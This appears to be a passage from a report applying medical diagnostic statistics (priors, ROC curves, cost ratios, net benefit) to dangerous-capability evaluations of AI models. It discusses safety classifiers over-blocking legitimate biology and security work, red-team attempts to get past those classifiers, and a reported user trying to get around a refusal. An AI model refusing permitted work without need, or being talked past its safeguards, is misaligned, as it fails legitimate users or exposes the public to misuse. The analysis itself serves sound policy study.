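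There is good evidence that the classes are growing. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. It projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection is uncertain, with scenarios for 2027 ranging from about 10 to 80 models. For the EU's lower threshold, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

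Neither forecast shows that prevalence will rise, because prevalence also depends on how many of the new models have the capability. It could rise because developers learn to get more ability out of the same amount of computation, so a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 should be more capable than one from 2023. But it could also fall, because as computation gets cheaper, more developers will exceed that threshold with specialised models that have nothing to do with biology or hacking. The first effect seems likely to be stronger for general-purpose language models, though no one appears to have measured it.

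Prevalence also changes at different speeds in different classes of models, because a repository keeps its old models while each year's flagships are a new group. Suppose a repository holds 1,000 models without the capability, and developers add 100 new ones in a year, half of which have it. Prevalence is then 50% among the year's new models but 4.5% in the repository (50 of 1,100), so the capability is common in one group and rare in the other.

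If a popular open model turned out to have a dangerous capability, copying could add thousands of entries that have it within weeks. According to the report that Constellation Research quotes, people added between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or around 40,000 in total.

When prevalence rises, past experience with an evaluation becomes misleading. Suppose prevalence goes from 1% to 10% in a year while the evaluation stays the same. Staff may dismiss this year's flags because they remember that about 85% of last year's were false alarms, even though two thirds of this year's are correct. They may also trust negative results too much. About 1 in 87 cleared models now has the capability, up from about 1 in 940 a year ago.

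### A prior for a single model

A developer with one new model doesn't have a population to screen. The model either has the capability or it doesn't, so there is no prevalence to measure. The developer can still use Bayes' rule by replacing the prevalence with a prior, which is the probability the developer gives to the model having the capability before seeing the test result.

The most useful information for setting the prior for a new model is usually its predecessor's score and how much better the new model is in general. A prior of a few per cent may be reasonable if the predecessor scored far below the cutoff and the new model is only slightly better at coding, science and reasoning. If the predecessor narrowly missed the cutoff and the new model is much better, 50% may be too low.

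Developers could make this less arbitrary by checking how well the method would have worked in the past. Epoch AI does this with its estimates of training computation. It takes a model whose computation it knows, hides the figure, estimates it from the model's benchmark scores, and compares the estimate with the known figure. A developer could similarly hide an old model's score on a dangerous capability evaluation and try to predict it from the model's general ability. This would show how well the developer can predict evaluation scores, but not the capability itself.

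A developer that bases its prior on a narrower class of models should use the same class for the error rates. Otherwise, it can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a developer chooses a prior of 50% because its model is very strong in general, then applies the likelihood ratio of 18 to a flag and gets a probability of 94.7%. That ratio assumes a specificity of 95%, which may come from a mixed group that includes many weak models. If the specificity is only 80% (another invented figure) for strong models that fall just short of the capability threshold, the likelihood ratio falls to 90/20 = 4.5 and the probability to 81.8%.

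An obvious objection is that the prior is a guess, and that putting it into Bayes' rule only makes it look scientific. Two careful people could look at the same predecessor model and choose priors of 10% and 50%. A developer that wants to release its model also has an incentive to choose a low number, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

The objection is right that no single prior deserves much trust, but a developer who leaves out the prior and treats a flag as proof, or dismisses it as a probable false alarm, is still assuming something about how likely the capability was. A better response is to report the results over a range of priors, much as Manski recommends for clinicians who know prevalence only roughly. With priors from 10% to 50%, and the original error rates, a flag puts the probability that the model has the capability between 66.7% and 94.7%. People who disagree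 about the prior within that range can therefore still agree that a flagged model probably has the capability. A clear result leaves a probability between 1.2% and 9.5%, an eightfold difference that could easily decide whether a release is acceptable.

Using a range of priors helps only if the range is reasonably narrow. With priors from 0.1% to 50%, the probability that a flagged model has the capability runs from 1.8% to 94.7%, which is too wide to be useful. The developer still has to defend the ends of its range, but that is easier than defending a single number. It should also vary the error rates, and it should write down the range of priors before running the test so that it can't adjust them to get the answer it wants.

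### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

When many models have taken the same evaluation, the share it flags gives some information about how common the capability is. On its own, that share is a poor estimate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed detections. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a simple correction in 1978 that can be used if the error rates are known.

Flags come from two groups. If π is the prevalence,

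flag rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

π = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example of 2,000 models, the evaluation flags 117, or 5.85%. The formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%, which is the correct prevalence. A flag rate of 6% implies a prevalence of 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1.2%.

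A flag rate of 3% gives an estimated prevalence of −2.4%, which is impossible. An evaluation with a specificity of 95% should flag 5% of models even if none of them has the capability, so a lower rate means that either the result is a fluke or the specificity on these models is higher than 95%. A fluke is quite possible in a small sample but not in a sample of thousands of independent models. In a sample that large, the low flag rate is useful in its own right, because an evaluation that flags only 3% of the models must have a specificity of about 97% or more for that group.

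Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) do something similar when estimating what share of a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. They compare the model's behaviour on the benchmark with its behaviour on questions known to be in the training data and questions known not to be. For a yes-or-no test, their calculation reduces to the Rogan-Gladen formula. They then subtract a margin for sampling error to get a cautious lower bound, and set it to zero if it is negative. The bound is valid, but they call it "vacuous" at the sample sizes they used. With 2,000 models, a 6% flag rate and 95% confidence, their formula would give a lower bound of zero here too.

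The correction is unreliable at low prevalence because most flags are false alarms, so a small error in the specificity greatly changes the estimate. With a 6% flag rate, the estimated prevalence is zero if the specificity is 94%, 1.2% if it is 95%, and 2.3% if it is 96%. No one knows the specificity of a dangerous capability evaluation to within one percentage point. Even if it were known to be exactly 95%, sampling error would give a 95% interval from about zero to 2.4% for 2,000 independent models.

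The sample is even smaller for the most capable models. If this evaluation were run on all 33 models on Epoch AI's list, one flag would imply a prevalence of −2.3%, two would imply 1.2%, and three would imply 4.8%. Because only a few new flagship models come out each year, the formula can't replace a developer's prior based on its earlier models.

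## Where to put the cutoff

The evaluation in the examples so far has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, but both figures depend on the cutoff the developer chooses. An evaluation produces a score, such as the percentage of virology questions a model gets right. A developer who flags every model that scores 40% or more will catch more dangerous models than one who uses a cutoff of 60%, but will also flag more harmless ones.

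*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the problem with eye pressure, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma. In its example, normal eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so no cutoff separates the two groups. A doctor who lowers the cutoff from 30 to 20 finds more glaucoma but also gives more healthy people false alarms. Only a test with less overlap can reduce both kinds of error at once.

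### Drawing the ROC curve

Suppose that models without the capability average 0 on an evaluation, models with it average 2, and scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (the bell-shaped curve) with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented, and real scores may not be normally distributed. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, describe normal distributions as a typical assumption in medicine but note that other distributions fit better in some fields.

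To draw the curve, an evaluator starts with a cutoff so high that no model reaches it, then lowers it in steps. At each step, the evaluator calculates the share of each group that scores at or above the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 54.6 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 7.4 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 0.14 |
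| −1 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 0.02 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at each cutoff. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the developer flags nothing, to the top right, where the developer flags everything. A test no better than chance gives a straight diagonal line, and a better test gives a curve that bends closer to the top left corner.

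The slope in the last column is the number of percentage points of sensitivity that the developer gains for each extra point of false alarms when lowering the cutoff very slightly. The models that this adds all have almost exactly the same score, so the slope equals the likelihood ratio of that score, which is the height of one bell curve divided by the height of the other. For a score s in this example,

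slope = exp(−(s − 2)²/2) / exp(−s²/2) = exp(2s − 2)

The likelihood ratio of a flag differs from the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 84.1/15.9, or 5.3, because most flagged models score well above 1. A score of exactly 1 has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either way. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* (Kallner, 2017) treats the two ratios as the same quantity, which would put the cutoff in the wrong place.

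The procedure is much the same for real data, which come as a list of cases. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, uses simulated ratings of 50 diseased and 60 healthy cases, from 1 (almost certainly healthy) to 5 (almost certainly diseased). If only a 5 counts as positive, the sensitivity is 44% and the false alarm rate is 2%. Counting the 4s as well raises these to 68% and 5%, adding the 3s raises them to 78% and 18%, and adding the 2s raises them to 90% and 50%. Expert ratings of how useful a model's answers would be to an attacker could produce a curve in the same way.

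### What the area under the curve leaves out

Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the capability scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. It is 50% for a test no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one. In the example it is 92%.

The AUC is useful for comparing tests, but a developer can't use it to choose a cutoff. It covers every possible cutoff, and calculating it requires neither the prevalence nor how serious each kind of error is. Kallner points out that any number of different curves can have the same area. Suppose a second evaluation gives models without the capability the same scores as the original does, but its scores for models with the capability average 3.16, with a standard deviation of 2. Its AUC is also 92%. At a false alarm rate of 1.6%, it detects 69% of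 dangerous models, compared with 44% for the original. At a false alarm rate of 56%, it detects 95%, compared with 98% for the original. Which evaluation is better depends on how many false alarms the developer is willing to accept.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, recommends using the AUC early in a test's development, when nobody has settled the prevalence or the costs, and argues that no cutoff is needed yet. This seems right for researchers who publish a new benchmark without knowing who will use it or for what.

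### Deriving the best cutoff

Let p be the probability that a model has the capability, given its score. Count the cost of a false alarm as 1 and the cost of a missed detection as L. Each cost is the difference between making that error and making the right decision about the same model. (How to estimate L is a separate problem.)

If the developer flags the model, the expected cost is 1 − p, because flagging is a mistake only if the model lacks the capability. If the developer clears it, the expected cost is L × p. Flagging is cheaper when

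1 − p < L × p, or p / (1 − p) > 1/L

The developer should therefore flag a model when the posterior odds that it has the capability exceed 1/L. If a missed detection is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the odds need only be better than 1 to 100.

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score, and that likelihood ratio is the slope of the ROC curve. The best cutoff is therefore at the point where

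slope = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] / L

Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. It can be applied as a single cutoff score as long as higher scores are always stronger evidence of the capability.

The rule can also be understood as weighing extra detections against extra false alarms. In another example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts on any chance of cancer above 5% catches 80% of cancers and raises false alarms for 20% of healthy women. Acting on any chance above 2% raises those figures to 95% and 50%. If 5% of women have cancer, then among 10,000 women the 2% cutoff finds 75 more cancers and causes 2,850 more false alarms, or 38 for each extra cancer. That cutoff is better only if L is more than 38.

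Medical researchers do use these methods to choose cutoffs. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies the slope rule to measurements of liver stiffness in six scenarios. *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests*, on tuberculosis in Chadian cattle, reaches the same point on the curve by minimising the expected cost per animal:

L × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

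In these formulas, prevalence matters as much as how bad each kind of error is. Many philosophers of science hold that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on social or moral values, such as how bad an error would be. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that setting that standard also requires considering base rates. If L is 10 in the two-distribution example and prevalence rises from 1% to 10%, the best cutoff falls from 2.15 to 0.95. A developer who kept the cutoff at 2.15 would still miss 56% of dangerous models, compared with about 15% at the new cutoff.

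### Why a low PPV can be right

With a prevalence of 1%, the best slope is 99/L. Setting exp(2s − 2) equal to 99/L gives

best cutoff = 1 + ½ ln(99/L)

The table shows the results for three values of L. The counts are for 10,000 models, 100 of which have the capability.

| L | Best cutoff | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Missed detections | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 56 | 158 | 22% |
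| 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 1,583 | 5% |
| 1,000 | −0.16 | 98% | 56% | 2 | 5,565 | 1.7% |

All three developers use the same test on the same models, and each has chosen the best cutoff for its value of L. When L is 100, even the best cutoff produces flags that are about 95% false alarms. Raising it to 2.15 would increase the PPV from 5% to 22% and avoid 1,425 false alarms, but it would also miss 40 more dangerous models. Because each miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the total loss would rise from about 3,160 to about 5,740.

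The PPV is misleading here because it averages over all flagged models, while the choice of cutoff depends on the models at the edge. When L is 100, a model should be flagged even if it has only a 1% chance of having the capability. If the PPV is below 1/(1 + L), the flags as a group do more harm than good and the cutoff is too low. For the three values of L in the table, 1/(1 + L) is about 9%, 1% and 0.1%. A PPV above that level doesn't show that the cutoff is right.

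A high L also changes what the evaluation is for. At a prevalence of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, which exceed 1/100. A developer whose L is 100 should therefore put safeguards on even an untested model, and use the evaluation to find models that can safely do without them. When L is 1,000, the evaluation clears only 44% of the harmless models. When L is 10, the developer should leave an untested model without safeguards and use the evaluation to find models that need them.

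Metz gives doctors two pieces of advice that conflict when the thing being screened for is both rare and catastrophic. When a disease is rare, he warns, they must keep the false alarm rate low, or needless follow-up will burden patients and the health system. He also says they should accept more false alarms when finding the disease is of overriding importance. A developer facing this conflict needs the formula to decide. In the example, a developer with an L of 1,000 who kept the false alarm rate at 1.6% would miss 56 dangerous models, compared with 2 if it flagged more than half of all harmless models.

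Metz's worry does point to a weakness in the formula, which counts the 5,000th false alarm as no more harmful than the first. If staff stop taking flags seriously after thousands of false alarms, each further one does more damage. L is then lower than the developer thought, and the best cutoff is higher.

Developers can also set more than one cutoff. Swets and colleagues suggest two or three when there are several possible responses of different strength. An AI developer could monitor a model's use above a low cutoff and restrict who may use the model above a higher one. Unnecessary monitoring is less burdensome than unnecessary restrictions, so if monitoring prevents much of the same harm, its L is higher and its cutoff should be lower.

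### Youden's index and its hidden cost ratio

Many medical researchers choose the cutoff that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. This equals the sensitivity minus the false alarm rate, or the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. That height is greatest where the curve runs parallel to the diagonal, with a slope of 1.

Substituting a slope of 1 into the rule gives L = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence. Using Youden's index therefore means treating a missed detection as 99 times as bad as a false alarm at a prevalence of 1%, 999 times as bad at 0.1%, and equally bad at 50%. Youden introduced the index in 1950 as a measure that treats both errors as equally undesirable and does not depend on the relative sizes of the two groups. Smits shows that the errors count equally only when prevalence is 50%, and that otherwise their relative weight depends on the group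 sizes.

In the two-distribution example, Youden's cutoff is 1 at any prevalence. At 1% prevalence, this cutoff is almost exactly right for a developer whose L is 100, but only by coincidence. Smits thinks the index makes sense when screening for a rare disease if a positive result only means a visit to the doctor, because a false alarm then does little harm. But Smits objects to using it by default, since people are unlikely to change their minds about how bad each error is whenever they test a different population.

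Every cutoff is the best one for some value of L. If prevalence is 1% and a developer in the example chooses a cutoff of 3, the slope is 54.6 and the implied L is 99/54.6, or about 1.8. That developer is acting as if releasing a dangerous model without safeguards were less than twice as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. Maximising the percentage of correct results implies an L of 1. The cutoff is then 3.30, and the evaluation misses about 90% of the dangerous models.

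Smits claims that test developers don't need an exact cost ratio, only an idea of which error is more important to avoid. That seems too optimistic for rare capabilities. All three developers in the table agree that a missed detection is worse, yet their cutoffs produce anywhere from 158 to 5,565 false alarms. Developers also need at least a rough idea of how much worse a missed detection is.

### Obstacles to using the method on AI models

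A developer needs the ROC curve to find the best cutoff, and drawing one requires models whose true status is known. Metz suggests that about 100 cases can be enough for broad conclusions. Epoch AI listed only 33 models above the EU's compute threshold in mid-2025. At $1.9 million per model, laboratory trials for 100 models would cost $190 million.

With fewer models, the curve is very uncertain. Metz gives the standard deviation of a measured sensitivity as

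√[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (n − 1)]

where n is the number of cases that have the condition. If a developer knows of five models with the capability and the evaluation flags four, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Positive controls, which are models known to have the capability, could supply more cases. Adding small, weak models would not help, because they flatter the curve just as they inflate specificity.

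The way researchers decide whether a model is truly dangerous can also distort the curve. Swets and colleagues warn that if a scan helps determine which patients count as ill, researchers are partly scoring the scan against itself, which inflates its measured accuracy. Similarly, a developer that decides which models are dangerous mainly from their evaluation scores will get a nearly perfect curve whether or not the evaluation detects dangerous capabilities.

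Even with a good curve, the cutoff applies only to scores obtained in the same way. A model can score higher with better instructions, more attempts or access to software tools. Suppose a developer in the example sets the cutoff at 0.99 and then tests new models with weaker prompting, which lowers every score by 1. Sensitivity falls from 84% to 50%, although the models are just as dangerous as before. If a better set of tools raises every score by 1 instead, the false alarm rate jumps from 16% to 50%. (If attackers would have the same tools, some of those models may really have the capability, and the developer needs to reconsider which group they belong to.)

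Prompting may also help some models more than others. If this adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores in both groups, the AUC falls from 92% to 84%. Moving the cutoff can't recover the lost information. Developers can reduce the problem by settling on a test procedure before they choose the cutoff, and by measuring the curve again whenever they change the procedure.

The method also fails when every new model scores near the maximum. Suppose 99% of flagship models with the capability get the top score, but so do 95% of those without it. A top score then has a likelihood ratio of only 99/95, or 1.04. If the prior probability that a model has the capability is 10%, a top score raises it to only 10.4%. Moving the cutoff doesn't help, because nearly all the models have the same score.

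As a test gets weaker, the best cutoff moves towards flagging almost everything or almost nothing, well before the test becomes completely uninformative. If the two averages in the example were 1 apart instead of 2, the best cutoff for an L of 10 would catch under 4% of dangerous models, and the best cutoff for an L of 1,000 would flag more than 96% of harmless ones. With a completely uninformative test, the developer can only compare the prior odds with 1/L to decide whether to flag every model or none, until there is a harder test.

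## What each kind of error costs

So far this report has assumed a value for L, the cost of a missed detection divided by the cost of a false alarm. To estimate L, a developer needs to know what users of a harmless model lose because of safeguards, and how much harm safeguards prevent when a model is dangerous. Developers and outside testers published several figures for users' losses in 2025 and 2026, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of the harm prevented.

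### What safeguards take away from users

The safety classifiers that block dangerous answers sometimes block harmless requests too. Developers call this a "false positive", but it is an error about one request, whereas a false alarm in a dangerous capability evaluation is an error about a whole model. Safeguards on any model will wrongly block some requests. When they were added because of a false alarm, users have harmless requests blocked and get almost no protection in return.

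*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested classifiers for weapons-related content on 5,000 real conversations with Claude. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reduced the share of flagged traffic to 0.05%, or 1 exchange in 2,000. Its classifiers use about a fortieth of the compute of an intermediate design, which used roughly 50% more than the original classifiers. If the original 23.7% still applies, the new classifiers add only about 1%.

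These are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. Suppose biologists account for 1% of exchanges (an invented figure) and receive all the refusals. An overall rate of 0.05% then means that the classifiers interrupt 5% of the biologists' exchanges.

The rate also depends on how much the classifiers cover. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable Claude model, a switch it calls a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that new classifiers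 had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but conceded that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic believes that Fable 5 could help someone build a biological weapon, so by its account these losses did not come from a false alarm. But a false alarm could cause similar losses if it led a developer to put the same safeguards on a model that lacked the capability.

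Security work has the same problem, because defenders often need to attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, where the classifiers cover tasks such as building exploits.

In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a microbiology researcher describes a colleague who wanted a literature summary on how saponin, a soap-like chemical, helps remove human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, all answered, and the colleague graded the best of them at 85%, above the 75% he gave the older Claude Opus 5. This was a single question, written and graded by the same person, but it suggests that refusals can also send users to models with weaker safeguards.

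Developers can also respond to a flag by delaying or restricting a release. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists delaying the model, limiting who can use it and turning off features as possible consequences of a High rating. Anthropic estimates that waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It chose to release the model sooner and block more of users' requests.

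Suppose staff in the example of 2,000 models get tired of false alarms and start ignoring one flag in three. If they can't tell which flags are real, they protect only 12 of the 20 dangerous models instead of 18. They also avoid acting on 33 false alarms, but when L is 100, the 6 extra misses do as much harm as 600 false alarms. No one appears to have measured how quickly staff start ignoring flags from AI evaluations.

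### How much harm a missed detection causes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most of that harm should not be counted as the result of a missed detection. Perhaps nobody will try to misuse the model, or those who try will fail in the laboratory. Some attackers would have succeeded without the model, and others would have got past the safeguards that a detection would have prompted.

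The cost of a missed detection is only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus what the developer and its users saved by not having them. Let H be the expected extra harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, e the share of that harm that safeguards prevent, and S the cost of the safeguards. A false alarm costs S and a missed detection costs eH − S, so

L = (eH − S) / S = eH/S − 1

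In an invented example, an attack would do $200 billion of damage, and releasing the model without safeguards adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of one, so H is $200 million. Safeguards cost $10 million and prevent 60% of the harm, or $120 million, so L is 120/10 − 1 = 11. Dividing the $200 billion by the $10 million would instead give 20,000.

Doctors face the same issue when a treatment only partly works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10% but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If the drug cut the risk by 20%, a 5% risk would be enough. Similarly, a safeguard that prevents half as much harm as another, with the same drawbacks, is justified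 only for models that are at least twice as likely to be dangerous.

In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past the final system's safeguards, Cunningham and colleagues found no single method that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. When they disguised requests and answers on a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. These results suggest that e is well above zero for attackers who depend on that model, but they don't show how many attackers would use another model instead.

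OpenAI tracks only "net new" dangers, meaning harm that people could not have caused without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. This is a sensible way to decide which dangers to track, but the harm from a missed detection depends on what attackers can get today, including other companies' models. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears six months after a release, safeguards on the first model prevent roughly six months' worth of harm.

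Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", which would make the preventable harm large. The saponin test is only weak evidence that the preventable harm is smaller, because an open model that can summarise published work on laboratory methods may still be far behind on the tasks that worry Anthropic.

### When the test should change the decision

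A test is useful for a decision only if its result could change what the developer does. Pauker and Kassirer worked this out for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should neither test nor treat if the disease is unlikely enough, should treat without testing if it is likely enough, and should order the test and follow the result if the probability is in between.

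*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* illustrates the upper limit with HIV patients in Uganda who may have tuberculosis. Some are so likely to have it that even a negative result from Xpert, a rapid test, would leave the probability high enough to justify treatment. The doctor should start treating these patients without testing them first, because the result would not change the decision.

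Both limits follow from the likelihood ratios, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. A developer should put safeguards on a model when the odds that it has the capability exceed 1/L. In the example of 2,000 models, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by 18 and a clear result multiplies them by 10/95. So a flagged model should get safeguards if

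L > 99/18 = 5.5

and a cleared model should get them if

L > 99 × 95/10 = 940

If L is below 5.5, no model should get safeguards, even if the test flagged it. If L is between 5.5 and 940, the developer should safeguard only the flagged models. If L is above 940, every model should get safeguards, including the 1,883 that the test cleared, because leaving the 2 dangerous models among them without safeguards would do more harm than safeguarding the 1,881 harmless ones unnecessarily.

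Both limits fall as the capability becomes more common:

| Prevalence | Safeguard no model if L is below | Safeguard every model if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55.5 | 9,490 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 940 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 85.5 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 9.5 |

A regulator screening a public repository at 0.1% prevalence would need an L of almost 10,000 to justify safeguards on models the test clears. A developer whose next flagship has a 50% chance of being dangerous needs an L of only 9.5. If that developer thinks L is 100, it should add the safeguards whatever the test shows. At that L, a test with these error rates can change the decision only when the prior probability is between about 0.06% and 8.7%.

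In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had put early versions of its biology safeguards on several models it considered below the threshold, including o3. It also used these deployments to find faults in the safeguards before it needed them for more capable models, a benefit that the simple formula for L leaves out.

The upper limit in the table is always 171 times the lower one, the ratio of the two likelihood ratios. A more accurate test widens this range. With a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, the test would be worth following at 1% prevalence for any L between 1 and about 9,800. The limits also assume a fixed cutoff. A developer with an L of 2,000 could lower the cutoff until a clear result was strong enough evidence to justify releasing a model without safeguards, but the test would then clear fewer models.

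The more expensive a test is, the narrower the range in which it is worth running. This effect hardly matters for a set of multiple-choice questions, but it matters for a laboratory trial that costs $1.9 million.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to compare the three policies on one scale in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, counts correct detections and subtracts false alarms after converting them into the same unit:

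net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w = 1/L is the odds at which the decision-maker would be undecided. Vickers and colleagues compare w to an exchange rate between false alarms and correct detections.

For the example with an L of 100,

net benefit = 0.90 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0085

Multiplying this by 2,000 models gives 17.0, so the test is as good as a method that finds 17 dangerous models and raises no false alarms. The table gives the corresponding figures for other values of L, along with the net benefit of putting safeguards on every model.

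| L | Safeguard no model | Follow the test | Safeguard every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −15.0 | −640 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.1 | −178 |
| 100 | 0 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 18.0 | 19.8 |

People who assign different values to L can use the table to see whether they disagree about the decision. Someone who thinks L is 10 and someone who thinks it is 500 should both follow the test. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test when it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences, so people don't have to agree on one number. If the reasonable range for L runs from 3 to 10,000, no policy in the table is best across all of it.

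### The dispute over L

Anthropic argued for blocking almost all biology on Fable 5 because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", while false positives were frustrating but could be reduced later. This is a strong argument because false positives are easier to reverse. Anthropic removed most of the biology fallbacks about two months after launch, whereas no one can undo a pandemic. OpenAI similarly rejects the idea that a developer should "wait and see" whether a biological attack happens before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

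The opposing argument is that restrictions are certain to harm people doing valuable work. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that if every new model had Fable 5's original safeguards, users could not ask about their own health or get help with undergraduate biology. The biologist also thinks AI could greatly speed up the discovery of new treatments, and that alarming claims about AI may lead governments to restrict laboratory science. If so, false alarms can also lead to deaths. Useful and dangerous research can be closely related. Anthropic's own example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from snake venom.

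Part of this argument is the biologist's complaint that Anthropic has given little public evidence of its models' competence in biology. That is a reason to lower the prior odds that the capability exists, but it would be a mistake to also lower L for the same reason.

At 1% prevalence, there are 99 harmless models for each dangerous one, and the prior odds already include all 99. The recurrence of false-alarm costs with every release therefore lowers L only if each further false alarm does more damage than the last, for example because researchers give up on the restricted models.

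Both sides can find support in five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which researchers used Claude for work on pathogens or toxins. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes one user at a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to get around the block.

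Despite that headline, Anthropic did not claim that the researchers meant to build weapons, according to *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek news report from Dnews. The report also cites the virologist Kristian Andersen's objection in *Science* that many, and perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology. The blocks delayed ordinary research if he is right, but they may have prevented something serious if he is wrong about even one experiment. The cases don't help much in estimating L, because nobody knows what the researchers would have done with the answers.

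### When L could be 10 or 10,000

In the invented example with $200 billion of damage, the least certain number is the 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing the model leads to an attack. At 1% prevalence, the developer should safeguard no model if the chance is 1 in 10,000 (L is 0.2), follow the test if it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 (L is 11 or 119), and safeguard every model if it is 1 in 10 (L is about 1,200). An expert who can only place the chance somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 can't rule out any of these three policies.

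A developer still has to choose, and the usual method is to compare expected costs. The right L is the average cost of a missed detection divided by the average cost of a false alarm, so it depends on which cost is uncertain. Suppose L is equally likely to be 10 or 10,000. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 316, which suggests following the test. If only the harm is uncertain and a false alarm always costs 1, the average cost of a missed detection is 5,005, so every model should get safeguards. If only the cost of safeguards is uncertain, the effective L is about 20, and the developer should follow the test.

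Averaging gives great weight to the worst case. If L has a 90% chance of being 10 and a 10% chance of being 10,000, its average is 1,009, which is still enough to justify safeguards on cleared models. This is the precautionary argument, and it is why people who think a catastrophe is unlikely can still support broad restrictions. The decision may then depend almost entirely on a guess about an extreme case.

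The same reasoning should apply to false alarms. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a false alarm does ten times as much harm as expected, perhaps because it delays an important medicine. The average harm from a false alarm rises from 1 to 1.9, L falls to about 530, and the best policy is once again to follow the test. A developer who considers the worst case for misuse but only the typical case for restriction will overestimate L.

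### Cheaper and graduated safeguards

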